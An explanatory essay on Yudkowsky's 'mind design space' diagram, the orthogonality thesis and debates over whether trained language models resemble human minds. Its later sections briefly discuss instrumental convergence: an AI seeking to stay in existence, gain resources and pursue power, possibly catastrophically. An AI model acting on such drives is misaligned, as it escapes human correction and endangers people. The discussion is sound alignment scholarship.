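# Yudkowsky's "The Design Space of Minds-in-General" and the tiny human dot

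## What the 2008 post and its diagram say

Mind design space is the set of all possible minds, pictured as a map on which similar minds lie close together. The best-known drawing of that map comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's short blog post of 25 June 2008. Yudkowsky worked on the risks of AI at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The forum LessWrong now hosts the post, and dozens of later posts there link to it. Yudkowsky was still using the image in 2023.

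*The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (Yudkowsky, 2008) starts with a question people ask Yudkowsky about what AIs will be like and what they will do. He calls it a trick question because it assumes that AIs form a natural class, a group whose members have enough in common that studying some of them tells you about the rest. Humans do form such a class, but he argues that "AI" covers nearly everything outside that small class. He compares it to "having a word for everything that isn't a duck". Nobody can tell you much about non-ducks in general, since they include everything from herons to planets.

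### The regions of the map

The diagram shows a sphere with nested regions. The smallest is a dot that holds every human mind. Around it lies an ellipse of transhuman minds, which may be far smarter than any of us but which we would still recognise as people in some sense. A wider region holds posthuman minds, meaning whatever a transhuman might grow up into. The rest of the sphere is minds-in-general, which includes possible AIs too strange to count even as posthuman.

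The sphere sits inside a larger space of optimization processes. An optimization process is anything that steers outcomes toward some target, whether or not it is a mind. Yudkowsky needs this larger space to include natural selection, which produces eyes and wings without thinking. He puts natural selection at the very bottom, in the form it took in some early tidal pool, where things copied themselves, mutated and sometimes died, before sex existed.

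Yudkowsky had already described much of this in words. *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2006), a chapter he drafted for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, describes a huge map with a tiny circle of humans in one corner, inside a slightly larger circle that holds all biological life. That version has no transhuman or posthuman regions. The 2008 version has them but drops the circle for other living things. One reader asked in the comments where cats would go, and guessed that they would be near humans because the two share so much brain anatomy. Neither version has axes or a way to measure distance, so readers have to judge "close together" and "tiny" by intuition.

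AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, was a hard case for Yudkowsky. At each step, AIXI considers every computer program that could be generating what it has observed so far. It gives each program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, so simple explanations count for more, then picks the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer can carry out this calculation. AIXI is enormously powerful in theory, but Yudkowsky doubted that we would recognise it as a mind, and joked that it could not recognise itself in a mirror. The usual reasoning is that AIXI considers only computable explanations of the world, and AIXI is not computable, so none of its explanations can contain AIXI.

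Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, asked for a proof. Yudkowsky pointed him to an old mailing-list argument about AIXI-tl, a simplified version of AIXI that a computer could in principle run. Legg granted that AIXI-tl could probably be "broken" but said that, without a proof, he would treat the remark about AIXI itself as an opinion. Another commenter suggested putting a computable version in front of a webcam and a mirror and rewarding it only when it printed "I recognize myself". It would eventually print that every time, passing the test without resolving the original doubt.

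Whether AIXI belongs inside the sphere depends on what a mind is, and the post never defines one. A commenter under *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* listed all that readers had to go on: a mind is an optimization process, what a human brain does counts, evolution doesn't, and AIXI may or may not. The commenter suggested that perhaps everyone should stop using the word. Yudkowsky did anticipate one bad kind of definition, which excludes any mind that doesn't do things your way, but he didn't supply a good one. The 2006 chapter says only that natural selection builds its machinery "without mindfulness", which is a nearly circular reason for not counting it as a mind.

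The philosopher Aaron Sloman anticipated this difficulty. His 1984 paper "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds" gave the idea its name, as Shanahan (2018), a researcher on AI and cognition, acknowledges in *The Space of Possible Minds*. Shanahan includes in the space extraterrestrial minds, minds that could have evolved but never did, and every AI we might build. Sloman treated humans, animals and machines alike as "behaving systems". In a passage that Mind Matters (2022) quotes, he urged readers to stop looking for "one major boundary" between things with minds and things without them. He expected many smaller divisions instead. If he was right, the outer edge of Yudkowsky's sphere is a drawing convenience, and we should expect awkward cases like AIXI. Yampolskiy (2014) later attempted the same task in *The Universe of Minds*, and began by equating all minds with software. That definition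 establishes what kind of thing the map contains, but not which software qualifies.

The lack of a definition of "mind" is a bigger problem for the diagram's outer boundary than for the advice Yudkowsky draws from the diagram. You can doubt that AIXI is a mind and still agree that "AI" covers too many different things for a single forecast to apply to all of them.

### Why the human dot is small

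Yudkowsky's *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008), posted the day before, gives the reason for the dot's size. It discusses complex adaptations, which are biological machinery that works only when many genes act together. Suppose an adaptation needs six genes, and one person in ten carries each of them, independently of the others. The chance that a given person has all six is 0.1 to the sixth power, or one in a million. The genes would then occur together so rarely that natural selection would have almost no working copies of the adaptation to favor.

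So evolution has to go one gene at a time. Gene A spreads because it is useful alone. Once nearly everyone has A, a gene B that depends on A becomes useful and spreads too. Sex reshuffles the genes in every generation, so a part that only some members of the species had would keep getting separated from the parts it needs. As a result, complex machinery, such as a bird's wings, ends up in every member of a sexually reproducing species, and individuals differ in smaller ways, such as how smooth their feathers are.

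Yudkowsky applies this to the brain. Everyone has a cerebellum, an amygdala and a prefrontal cortex, and people in every known culture seem to feel joy, fear and disgust and show them with the same facial expressions. He concludes that Einstein and the village idiot had nearly the same brain design, and that humans must be "very nearly clones".

Biologists have an obvious objection, that people differ partly for genetic reasons. The evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, accept that each person has a unique combination of genes and differs from others in tens of thousands of ways. They argue that evolution explains both this variation and a universal human nature. Some commenters on Yudkowsky's post thought he allowed for too little variation. One pointed out that gene B can start to spread when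 only 20 percent of the population has gene A, as long as B does no harm in the other 80 percent. Selection for B is then a fifth as strong as it would be if everyone had A. Others brought up variants that are advantageous only while rare, which selection can preserve indefinitely, and one suspected that some human personality types persist this way. Yudkowsky allowed one exception, for differences between the sexes.

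These are good objections to the word "necessarily" in Yudkowsky's claim that complex adaptations are universal, but they probably don't change the diagram much. People with a rare personality type still have the same cortex and the same emotions as everyone else, so the human dot gets only a little wider.

### ATP synthase and the petunia

The 2008 post opens its argument with ATP synthase, a rotating molecular machine that produces the fuel for cells. It is essentially the same in animals, plants and bacteria, and has barely changed in two billion years, because so many other genes came to depend on it that almost any mutation would break something. Two AI designs need not share anything like it, so Yudkowsky says they might be less alike than you and a petunia. Human engineers don't have to build gene by gene and, as he told a commenter on *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, can change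 many parts at once and make large jumps through the space of designs.

Phil Goetz, a commenter, agreed that the space of possible minds is very large but called the ATP synthase argument invalid. He wrote that ATP synthase is a building block, and that life builds very different things from roughly the same set of Lego. He parodied the argument by reasoning that because every English document contains the word "the", *Hamlet* might resemble a restaurant menu more than, say, a French novel resembles a Russian one.

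The first replies missed the point. One reader observed that some languages have no word for "the". Another restated Yudkowsky's argument that evolution locks working parts into place because other parts rely on them, while AI design has no such lock, so AIs don't form a natural class the way living things on Earth do. This reader asked what the objection was. A third commenter explained that sharing "the" doesn't make *Hamlet* more like an English menu than an English novel is like a Russian one, just as sharing ATP synthase doesn't make us more like petunias than like an AI. A fourth asked why two works from different cultures couldn't be as far apart as *Hamlet* and a menu. Someone answered that they could be but usually aren't, and that "world literature" is a valid category.

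Goetz is right about the inference, because a shared part is evidence of common ancestry but not of how similar the wholes are. The restated argument, which uses ATP synthase only as an example of how descent ties living things together, still holds. It supports the claim that two AI designs "might" be very different, since nothing forces them to resemble each other. It gives no reason to think that the AIs people actually build will differ that much, and the remark that works of literature "usually aren't" so far apart applies to this difference between what is possible and what gets built. A petunia is also an odd comparison for minds because, as a later commenter noted, petunias don't have minds.

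### Against putting yourself in its place

Yudkowsky's main target is anthropomorphism, which here means predicting a non-human system by assuming that it thinks or wants as a human does. The 2008 post describes two ways of doing this. In the first, you ask what you would do in the mind's position and take the answer as a forecast, which leads to false claims about what all minds do. In the second, you imagine the mind doing something, think of reasons you wouldn't do it, and conclude that no such mind could exist. This assumes that a sensible person inside the machine would read its source code and reject it, and it leads to false claims about what no mind does. Yudkowsky also argues that there are so many possible minds that we should distrust both kinds of claim.

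Yudkowsky explains in the 2006 chapter why the habit is so strong. Every powerful intelligence our ancestors met was another human, with a brain much like their own, so consulting their own brains was an easy and accurate way to predict it. He cites a 1996 experiment by Barrett and Keil, whose subjects firmly said that God could be in many places and attend to many events at once. Yet when they retold stories in which God saved people from drowning, they described God as being in one place and doing one thing after another. A second group made the same mistake, though less often, with matching stories about "Uncomp", a superintelligent computer with sensors covering the whole Earth. The experiment tested how people imagine such a computer and can't show how a real one would behave. It does suggest that sincerely believing an AI is alien does little to stop people from picturing it as a person.

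Yudkowsky's best example comes from old science fiction magazines, whose covers sometimes showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist probably never asked why a giant insect with its own evolutionary history would want a human woman. He treated her attractiveness as a property of hers, like height, that didn't depend on the insect's mind. In a blog version of the example, *Mind Projection Fallacy*, Yudkowsky remarks that the aliens never go after men in torn shirts.

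In the chapter, the artist then replies that the aliens, once they meet humans, might notice that soft skin is nicer than a hard shell and re-engineer themselves to prefer it. Yudkowsky answers that they might well be able to, but a creature that likes shells has no reason to want to stop liking them. The artist is still assuming the human preference, but now as something any intelligent being would work out for itself. This is the most useful part of the example, because people arguing about AI seldom claim outright that a machine will be like us. They tend to claim that anything clever enough would come to see things a certain way.

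A human-sounding prediction about an AI may still be true. Yudkowsky concedes that the method gives the right answer for at least one mind, your own. But he objects that it gives an equally confident answer for every other mind, whether or not that mind contains anything that would make the answer true. He recommends instead looking at how the particular mind is built and working out what follows.

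The chapter points out that engineers can build chips that reliably multiply because they choose a circuit they understand. They can do this even though no general procedure can predict what an arbitrary program will do.

### From designs to training

Engineers choose the general architecture and training procedure of today's language models, the systems behind chatbots. Training then sets billions of internal numbers that nobody writes by hand, so engineers don't pick the parts as the word "designs" suggests. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the model predicts each next word or word fragment in an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. After each batch of predictions, the procedure adjusts the numbers to make the correct continuations a little more likely. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model answers questions or attempts tasks and receives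 a score. The score may come from human raters, another model, or an automatic check, such as whether a program runs correctly. Training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well.

In his 2006 chapter, Yudkowsky worried about something like this, an AI that arises much as natural selection's products do, "through a similar accretion of working algorithms", without its makers having any deep understanding of how the whole system works. For such a system, "look at how it is built" mainly means looking at the text it learned from and the behaviour its training rewarded, because its makers know far more about those than about the resulting machinery.

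## How far the size of the space shows that intelligence does not fix goals

Knowing how engineers trained an AI helps you predict that AI. Yudkowsky also wanted to say something about all possible AIs, so he relied on the size of the space of possible minds.

### Counting minds

In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, Yudkowsky considers only minds that a trillion bits could fully specify, where a bit is a single 0 or 1. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible specifications, so a trillion bits allow 2^1,000,000,000,000, a number with about 301 billion digits. A universal claim ("every mind has property X") has that many chances to be false, since one exception disproves it. An existential claim ("at least one mind has property X") has just as many chances to be true. He therefore distrusts claims that all minds do something or that no mind does.

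The arithmetic is easier to follow with minds of only 30 bits, of which there are 2^30, or about 1.07 billion. Suppose each has a one-in-a-million chance of lacking some property, regardless of whether the others have it. You should then expect about 1,074 minds to lack it. The chance that none do is 0.999999^(2^30), or about one in 10^466. So even though almost every mind has the property, the claim that all of them do is almost certainly false.

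The near-certainty of finding an exception depends almost entirely on the assumption that the minds are independent. If they instead all have the property for one shared reason, and there is a one-in-a-million chance that this reason is mistaken, then there is a one-in-a-million chance that all 1.07 billion minds lack the property. The expected number of exceptions is still 1,074, but the chance of no exceptions rises from practically zero to 99.9999 percent.

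Some months after the post, a commenter made this objection with a real example. The commenter agreed that the count works when a property corresponds to one particular bit of the specification, but said it fails for properties that depend on how the whole mind operates. For example, no mind of a trillion bits can decide, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this, because if one could, you could write a second program that uses the first to predict its own behavior and then does the opposite. So this universal claim is true even though it has 2^1,000,000,000,000 chances to be false.

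Yudkowsky's claim doesn't cover a mind that solves the halting problem, because he wrote that the space contains a mind with "almost any kind of logically consistent property", and such a mind isn't logically consistent. But this means that someone has to establish that a property is consistent before they can use the number of possible minds to argue that some mind has it, and establishing consistency is usually the hard part.

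LessWrong users discussed the counting argument again in 2013. One pointed out that nearly all prime numbers are odd, so a prime picked at random is almost certainly odd, but this is no reason to doubt that 2 is even, because you have a separate and much better reason to think it is. Another replied that the count is still a reason not to believe you have found an exceptionless rule about minds unless you have a good reason to believe that particular rule.

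*I'm skeptical of Orthogonal* (Geraschenko, 2016) compared the argument from the size of the space to claiming that some integer must have two different prime factorizations because there are so many integers. Yudkowsky agreed that the size of the space doesn't settle the question. If it did, he replied, it would prove far too much, for instance that there are powerful agents with circular preferences, which prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. He still thought the argument a useful corrective for people who start by asking what this strange new species, AI, is going to want. Geraschenko granted that, but pointed out that you can deny that all AIs must share a goal without believing that every goal is possible for an AI. The size of the space therefore provides a starting presumption, which a decent argument about a specific property overrides.

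### Whether intelligent minds converge

A count of all possible minds gives unintelligent minds as much weight as intelligent ones. Another commenter under the 2008 post, who had worked at the Singularity Institute for a year, was annoyed that Yudkowsky ignored convergence among increasingly general intelligences. The commenter argued that effective minds all have to approximate the same rules of probabilistic reasoning, that intelligence requires curiosity, and that social animals that deal with each other repeatedly tend to end up cooperating and perhaps caring about each other. Others replied that human values depend on our whole evolutionary history, and that selfishness is also a stable state for a mind.

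In the 30-bit example, if only a thousand of the 1.07 billion minds are highly intelligent, you would expect 0.001 exceptions among them, so the number of minds no longer makes an exception likely. With a trillion bits, there are presumably far too many intelligent minds for this objection to rely on their scarcity, so it needs a shared reason why they would be alike. There is such a reason for good reasoning and curiosity, which are useful whatever you want. The reason offered for altruism applies only to creatures that live among others they can't simply ignore.

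*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a LessWrong post from 2026, makes a harsher case for convergence, in which minds do not converge on kindness. Its example is the familiar paperclip maximizer, a superintelligent AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. The post concedes that such a mind exists somewhere in the space. But as the AI learned new physics, it would have to keep translating "paperclip", a human-scale idea, into its new picture of the world, while rivals that simply pursued more capability would not have to do this extra work. Over time the winners would be minds that value intelligence for its own sake. One commenter replied that ants do very well without being clever, and the post itself allows that a single AI might win early and lock in its goal. The argument is about which minds would last in a long competition, so it does not settle which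 minds are possible.

### The little grey man

The day after he posted the diagram, Yudkowsky published *No Universally Compelling Arguments*. He repeats the count and infers that for any argument, however convincing we find it, at least one possible mind doesn't accept it. He then gives a better reason for the same conclusion.

Yudkowsky again argues against the idea that a sensible person inside the machine would overrule its programming on hearing a good enough argument. He answers that the code is the AI, not a set of suggestions handed to it. In his example, a certain transistor in a mind outputs +3 volts at the moment the mind accepts some argument. You could build a nearly identical mind with a trapdoor under that transistor and a little grey man inside, who climbs out at that moment and sets the output to −3 volts, so that this mind rejects the argument. For the argument to convince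 every mind, a little blue woman whom nobody built would have to appear from nowhere and strangle the grey man. Yudkowsky concludes that "compulsion is not a property of arguments" but of the minds that process them.

For any system that agrees, the recipe produces a specific one that doesn't, so it doesn't matter how many minds there are or whether their properties are independent.

The recipe for a dissenting mind doesn't guarantee that the mind thinks well. *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science*, a LessWrong post from 2013, applies the point to logic itself. Some possible minds accept "if A then B" and accept A but won't conclude B. Others expect that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again, and they defend this habit by saying that it has never worked before. According to the post, such minds probably wouldn't last long as AIs. The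 first commenter distinguished an argument that would convince literally anything, even a rock, from one that would convince any sufficiently sane and intelligent mind. The commenter thought that all sufficiently sane and intelligent minds should eventually accept relativity, but that a brilliant paperclip maximizer still wouldn't come to value life or beauty. If so, values differ from facts in some way that the recipe can't explain, because it can produce a mind that rejects arguments about either.

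There is also a dispute about the word "compelling". In the 2013 discussion of the count, one participant said that no philosopher of any significance had claimed that a moral argument would persuade everybody. Kantians claim instead that Kant's basic moral law (act only on a principle you could will everyone to follow) binds every rational being, including those who reject it. On that view, the grey man makes a mind irrational, but the law still binds it. When pressed to say what "binds" means, the participant suggested that nobody could reject the argument without contradicting themselves. Someone answered that a mind might put up with the contradiction. Kantians may be right about what a mind ought to accept, but for predicting what an AI will do, a mind that is bound by the law and unmoved by it is no different from one that isn't bound.

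### Bostrom's orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the independence of intelligence and goals its standard name, the orthogonality thesis. He starts from the same picture as Yudkowsky, with human minds in one tight cluster. Hannah Arendt, the political philosopher, and Benny Hill, the slapstick comedian, seem about as different as two people can be, but they are close neighbours in the space of possible minds. Bostrom writes that if you saw their brains side by side, you might not know which was whose.

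Bostrom also reuses Yudkowsky's bug-eyed monster, and adds that an AI could be even less like us than an alien. An alien would have evolved, so it might well care about food, injury or its young, and a social alien might resent freeloaders. An AI needn't care about any of these. It might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate the digits of pi forever. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects this separation of intelligence from values, calling evolved intelligence "inherently value-laden" because an organism's needs shape what it learns. Bostrom could agree about organisms, since his claim covers every mind that might be built, including minds that did not evolve.

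Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind may not have the memory for a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

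Bostrom's defence of the thesis draws on David Hume and doesn't use the picture of the tight cluster. Hume held that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act, because action also takes a desire. If he was right, a superintelligence could learn every moral truth and still not care. Bostrom argues that the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs do motivate. A strong enough desire for something else might outweigh those beliefs, or a highly intelligent agent might not have them. Bostrom also borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought the man irrational. Bostrom replies that the man could still be excellent at planning, and so intelligent in the sense that matters for predicting what he will do. *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Dung, 2024) also defends the thesis against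 philosophers who think that understanding morality brings the motivation to follow it.

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the thesis is about what is logically possible. It doesn't imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence a chosen goal, whether arbitrary or respectful of humans. Elsewhere in the paper he makes the stronger claim that an AI with a simple goal like counting sand would be easier to create than one with human-like values. This doesn't follow from the thesis, and people have disputed it. The commenter who believed in convergence thought that paperclips might be harder to specify than human values, and argued that shape and material aren't basic features of the world that a new AI would already have concepts for. Another commenter replied with instructions for bending 10 centimetres of steel wire.

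Bostrom also notes that an AI made by copying a person's brain into software in fine detail might inherit that person's motives, and might keep some of them even after becoming far more intelligent. He warns that the copying or the later enhancement could corrupt them. Still, you can learn much more about such an AI's motives from its origin than from the number of other possible minds.

### From the wide space to the cubes

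Arbital, a website on which Yudkowsky explained ideas about AI alignment, connects the diagram to the thesis by filing *Mind design space is wide*, a short page about the tiny human dot, under a much longer page, *Orthogonality Thesis*. The short page assumes a billion yes-or-no design choices, the long one assumes a million bits, and the 2008 post assumed a trillion. The argument works with any of these figures. The short page also draws the hopeful conclusion that if most minds would have some property we dislike, we may be able to find an unusual design without it.

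Arbital presents the thesis as an existential claim that the space contains at least one highly intelligent agent for almost any goal, not as a claim about what anyone would want to build. The size of the space is the first argument it lists, and it acknowledges that this argument is weak. If "there are lots of possible minds, so some want paperclips" is a good argument, then so is "there are lots of possible minds, so some believe that 2 + 2 = 5". Minds with that belief may well exist, but we would expect them to be limited or defective. For someone who finds wanting paperclips just as odd as believing that 2 + 2 = 5, the size of the space supports at best an "Ultraweak" version of the thesis.

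The better argument is a thought experiment in which aliens offer you a fortune for every paperclip you make. You could work out how to make a great many without special difficulty, and you would still eat and do useful science along the way. *Orthogonality*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same argument with tiny titanium cubes. For every mind that could work out how to make cubes in return for payment, there is another in which those calculations control its actions directly. This second mind could get top marks in an ethics exam and still go on making cubes.

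The cube-maker resembles the grey man but avoids his main weakness, which is that reversing a conclusion may wreck the mind's reasoning. The cube-maker's reasoning stays intact, and only its use changes. The same trick doesn't work for 2 + 2 = 5, because a mind that really used that sum would get its plans wrong.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, told Yudkowsky in a discussion on Arbital that 99 percent confidence in the thesis that intelligence does not fix goals was far too high. He suggested that only some goals might stay stable in a very powerful AI, or that systems that want only to spread their own influence might have a basic advantage. This didn't reassure him, because he thought human values were more likely to be lost than the goal of making paperclips.

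### Four claims that people run together

The diagram was made to illustrate the claim that many kinds of mind are possible, and it does that well. Even for this claim, the grey man is better evidence than the count.

The diagram lends only a little support to the further claim that any goal can go with high intelligence. It has no separate directions for intelligence and goals, so it can't show that one varies freely while the other stays fixed. It does put the burden of proof on anyone who says that a particular combination is impossible. The rest of the support comes from the cube argument and Hume.

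The diagram is misleading about how likely builders are to produce AIs with non-human goals, because a tiny human dot looks like long odds against human ones. The dot's size would mean long odds only if builders picked minds at random. *a tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for sliding from possibility to likelihood in this way. It quotes Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, asking why we should expect to hit a tiny target in an enormous space without a specific reason. The post suggests that there is a reason, since nearly all developers want an AI that people can live with, and making one may not be much harder than making any other kind. In the author's small poll, 14 of 16 people took the orthogonality thesis to mean that intelligence and goals have little or no relationship. In a differently worded poll, 10 of 13 chose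 answers about mere possibility, so the wording probably matters a lot. The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book says that orthogonality doesn't tell you which goals are easy to instil. That depends on what training produces, which is a separate dispute.

The conclusion that the result will be disastrous needs further premises. One is Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, which is that staying in existence and gaining resources help with almost any goal, even calculating pi. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) treats orthogonality as one step in such an argument and lists a separate premise that a superhuman AI that values power would pose catastrophic risks. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think the usual argument fails at an earlier step, because orthogonality is about skill at reaching given goals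 while forecasts of runaway AI are about general intelligence. Bostrom would probably answer that skill at reaching goals is dangerous enough. The diagram can't settle this, because it doesn't show how much power an AI would have or what it would do with it.

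## The case that trained AI lands near human minds, and the replies

Several critics think the size of the space of possible minds is irrelevant because people choose how to train an AI and what to train it on. In *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*, his reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, Ben Goertzel writes that the first human-level AIs "will not be random digital minds sampled haphazardly". Goertzel has spent decades trying to build such systems and once headed research at Yudkowsky's institute. He accepts that a mind picked at random would almost certainly not care about people, but he thinks picking one that way would be bizarre and difficult. He expects builders to make "mind children" instead, which start out with some version of human values and the job of serving at least some humans.

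SE Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares the argument from the size of mind design space with a creationist argument. Creationists argue that evolution couldn't have found working proteins because hardly any of the possible ones work. But evolution modifies proteins that already work rather than picking blindly, which is why the proteins our eyes use to detect red and green are about 96 percent alike. AI developers likewise start from earlier systems and from data that people produced. Yudkowsky has conceded that the size of the space doesn't settle which goals are possible, but Gyges quotes passages that still seem to assume a random draw, including a warning about a superintelligence with "a randomly generated utility function".

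Goertzel and Gyges are right that nobody draws minds at random, but a process that isn't random can still produce minds far from ours. Goertzel's "mind children" also depend on developers building what they intend.

### Pope's redrawn map

In a 2023 podcast interview, Yudkowsky described the space of minds as a "giant sphere" with all the humans in one tiny corner. He compared humans to cars of the same make and model in slightly different colours. Quintin Pope's *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) called this "extremely misleading". Pope works on AI alignment and put the chance of doom at around 5 percent.

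Pope first objects to the sphere, because real data almost never fill a space evenly. For example, a black-and-white photograph with a million pixels is a point in a space with a million dimensions, one for the brightness of each pixel, and nearly every point in that space is a picture of static. If you photograph one face while turning the head and dimming the lamp, the pictures vary in only two independent ways, so they lie on a thin, curved sheet whose intrinsic dimension is two. Pope thinks the powerful minds that people could build soon are similarly spread out, in a "hairball" of thin strands with vast gaps between them.

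One reason Pope gives is that few learning processes work. He lists eleven things researchers have tried, such as evolving network designs and letting networks edit their own internal numbers, and says that mostly they don't work very well. The recipe that does work resembles the brain's. It builds a model of the world mainly through prediction, then uses a relatively small amount of reinforcement learning to direct it. The researchers who found it were mostly looking for whatever handled language well, so Pope takes the resemblance as a sign that there aren't many alternatives. The comparison has support from *predictive coding*, a neuroscience theory that the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input and corrects itself when it is wrong. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls this a very close though not exact analogue of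 how language models learn.

Pope's other reason is that near-future AIs will learn mostly from human text, much of it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. He thinks this data matters more than the details of the learning process, which take far less information to describe. On his redrawn map, human minds are spread quite widely among the minds we might build, because people's lives differ a lot while most AIs learn from much the same text. But Pope pointed out in the comments that the map also has separate strands of AI minds far from any human.

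### What the two network papers show

Pope cites two papers as evidence that similar training produces similar minds. Both predate ChatGPT, and neither covers anything like today's largest language models.

The more striking result is in *Low Dimensional Landscape Hypothesis is True* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2021). Training normally adjusts all of a network's internal numbers freely. Li and colleagues allowed changes in only 40 directions, each a fixed pattern for changing many numbers together, and got performance comparable to ordinary training. Pope's example is a photo-classifying network with nearly 30 million numbers. He infers that the networks this method can produce have an intrinsic dimension of 40 or less.

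A commenter wondered where the 40 directions came from. If you picked 40 of the network's numbers at random, and each supplied about three useful bits, you would have only 120 bits. That might be enough to recognise handwritten digits but probably not for anything harder, so the commenter guessed, correctly, that a lot of work had gone into choosing the directions. Li and colleagues derive them from the path that training takes. The commenter added that you could even use a single direction, the one that training ended up following. That wouldn't mean that networks vary in only one way. The 40 directions show that a successful run has a simple path, but you can infer little from them about how far apart different runs end up. Pope grants that ordinary training is much less restricted, though he still expects its results to have a tiny intrinsic dimension.

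*Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022) is more relevant, because it compares separately trained networks. A network represents each picture or word as a list of numbers, and two networks may use quite different numbers for the same item. The method instead describes each item by its similarity to a set of reference items, much as you could locate a town by its distances from ten others. The two networks' descriptions can then match well enough to join part of one network to part of the other without retraining. The paper's conclusion is conditional, since the method exploits a correspondence between sets of data "when present".

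Even if Pope is right that trained minds lie on thin strands, we don't know where those strands are. A thousand networks trained only on recordings of whale song would probably resemble one another closely, and none would be near the human dot. Pope therefore needs his claims about shared methods and shared data to show that trained minds resemble ours, because low intrinsic dimension shows only that they resemble one another.

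Another commenter thought that Pope and Yudkowsky hardly disagreed about the shape of the space. Yudkowsky's car analogy already implies that human minds have a low intrinsic dimension of three, since colours vary in three ways. If the minds we could build vary in 40 ways and humans differ in only three of them, humans still occupy a small part of the space. Pope answered that training on human-like data had brought networks surprisingly close to human behaviour, despite "huge gaps" between what language models and brains learn from. He thought networks could feasibly get close to human values without copying every quirk of the brain. Yudkowsky asked Pope for his strongest point and replied only to that one, which was about whether current AIs improve themselves.

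The shared learning method is weaker evidence than it looks, because people and language models are rewarded for different things. In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, Steven Byrnes divides the brain into a large, general learning system and older parts, the hypothalamus and brainstem, which supply innate drives such as avoiding pain and seeking sweet food. He guessed that a full description of the human reward system would take thousands of lines of code. Jacob Cannell called that estimate reasonable, even though he believes in simpler innate drives than Byrnes does. Developers don't build anything comparable into a language model.

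A commenter on Pope's post compared a dog with a cat. The commenter once told a dog to do something without knowing that its owner had forbidden it, and the dog was miserable even though the owner was in another country. The commenter's cat had learned to steal food when nobody was watching and seemed proud of it. These are only anecdotes, but similar scolding apparently taught the two animals different lessons, even though a dog and a cat have far more in common with each other than either has with a language model.

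### Learning a mind from its text

Jacob Cannell's own case for human-like AI relies mainly on the training data. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023) starts with *distillation*, a standard way of copying a neural network whose insides you can't see. You collect many examples of the network's inputs and outputs, then train a second network to give the same outputs. Cannell argues that training on the internet distills people in the same way. He reasons that the text is a partial record of human thought, so a network that learns to reproduce it becomes a partial copy of human minds. He concludes that the width of mind design space is "completely irrelevant". Bostrom had allowed that an AI copied from a person's brain might inherit that person's motives, and Cannell extends a similar hope to an AI that learns from what people wrote.

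Cannell says his view predicted well in advance that language models would share our quirks. As examples, he says the models of 2023 could write poems and code but struggled to multiply numbers, and were susceptible to flattery. The multiplication example is weak, because any network that can do only limited computation per word would have trouble with long multiplication, whoever wrote its training text. Flattery is better evidence, because it is hard to see why a system would respond to it unless it had learned from people who do.

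Copying people this way has limits that ordinary distillation doesn't. An engineer can usually feed the original network any input and record the answer, but the internet contains only what people chose to write, and leaves out most of what they were seeing and feeling at the time. It also comes from many writers, so the copy has no single person to resemble. Cannell calls the copying partial and concedes that it doesn't strongly imply that AI will be aligned by default, with aims that match what people want. But he thinks it defeats the argument that AI will be misaligned by default.

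### Predicting a writer and being one

In April 2023, Yudkowsky argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that pre-training GPTs, OpenAI's language models, on human text does not justify inferring that they think like humans. He imagines a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. The writer can pick 89 and 97 and multiply them to get 8,633. A model reading from left to right gets 8,633 first and has to factor it to predict the primes. If the primes are long enough, this is practically impossible, even though the writer can still multiply them easily. He also notes that some text reports experimental results or the day's news, which perhaps nobody could have predicted.

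Yudkowsky says the same of human error. A model in pre-training learns to predict people's mistakes, which is different from being prone to them. An actress who knows you well enough to play you and make exactly the mistakes you would make isn't necessarily as error-prone as you are. Yudkowsky concludes that predicting text is different from being a human, and harder, so it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking as humans do.

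Commenters generally accepted that training a model to predict human text keeps rewarding ability beyond the human level. Yudkowsky endorsed a reading in which "harder" means little more than that, and which applies equally to chess. Several commenters objected to his conclusion about how the models think. They argued that perfect prediction would take godlike ability, but a real network has limited resources and has to find efficient ways to predict well.

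Sometimes the way to predict a writer that takes the least computation is to do what the writer does. Suppose a pupil always forgets to carry and writes that 47 + 38 = 75. You can predict this pupil's answers by adding without carrying. But a language model also has to predict accountants, so it needs the correct method too, and some way of telling which kind of writer produced the text. It could therefore use many human ways of thinking without being much like any one human. Yudkowsky's comparison of the model to an actress, who can stop playing a part, would then still apply.

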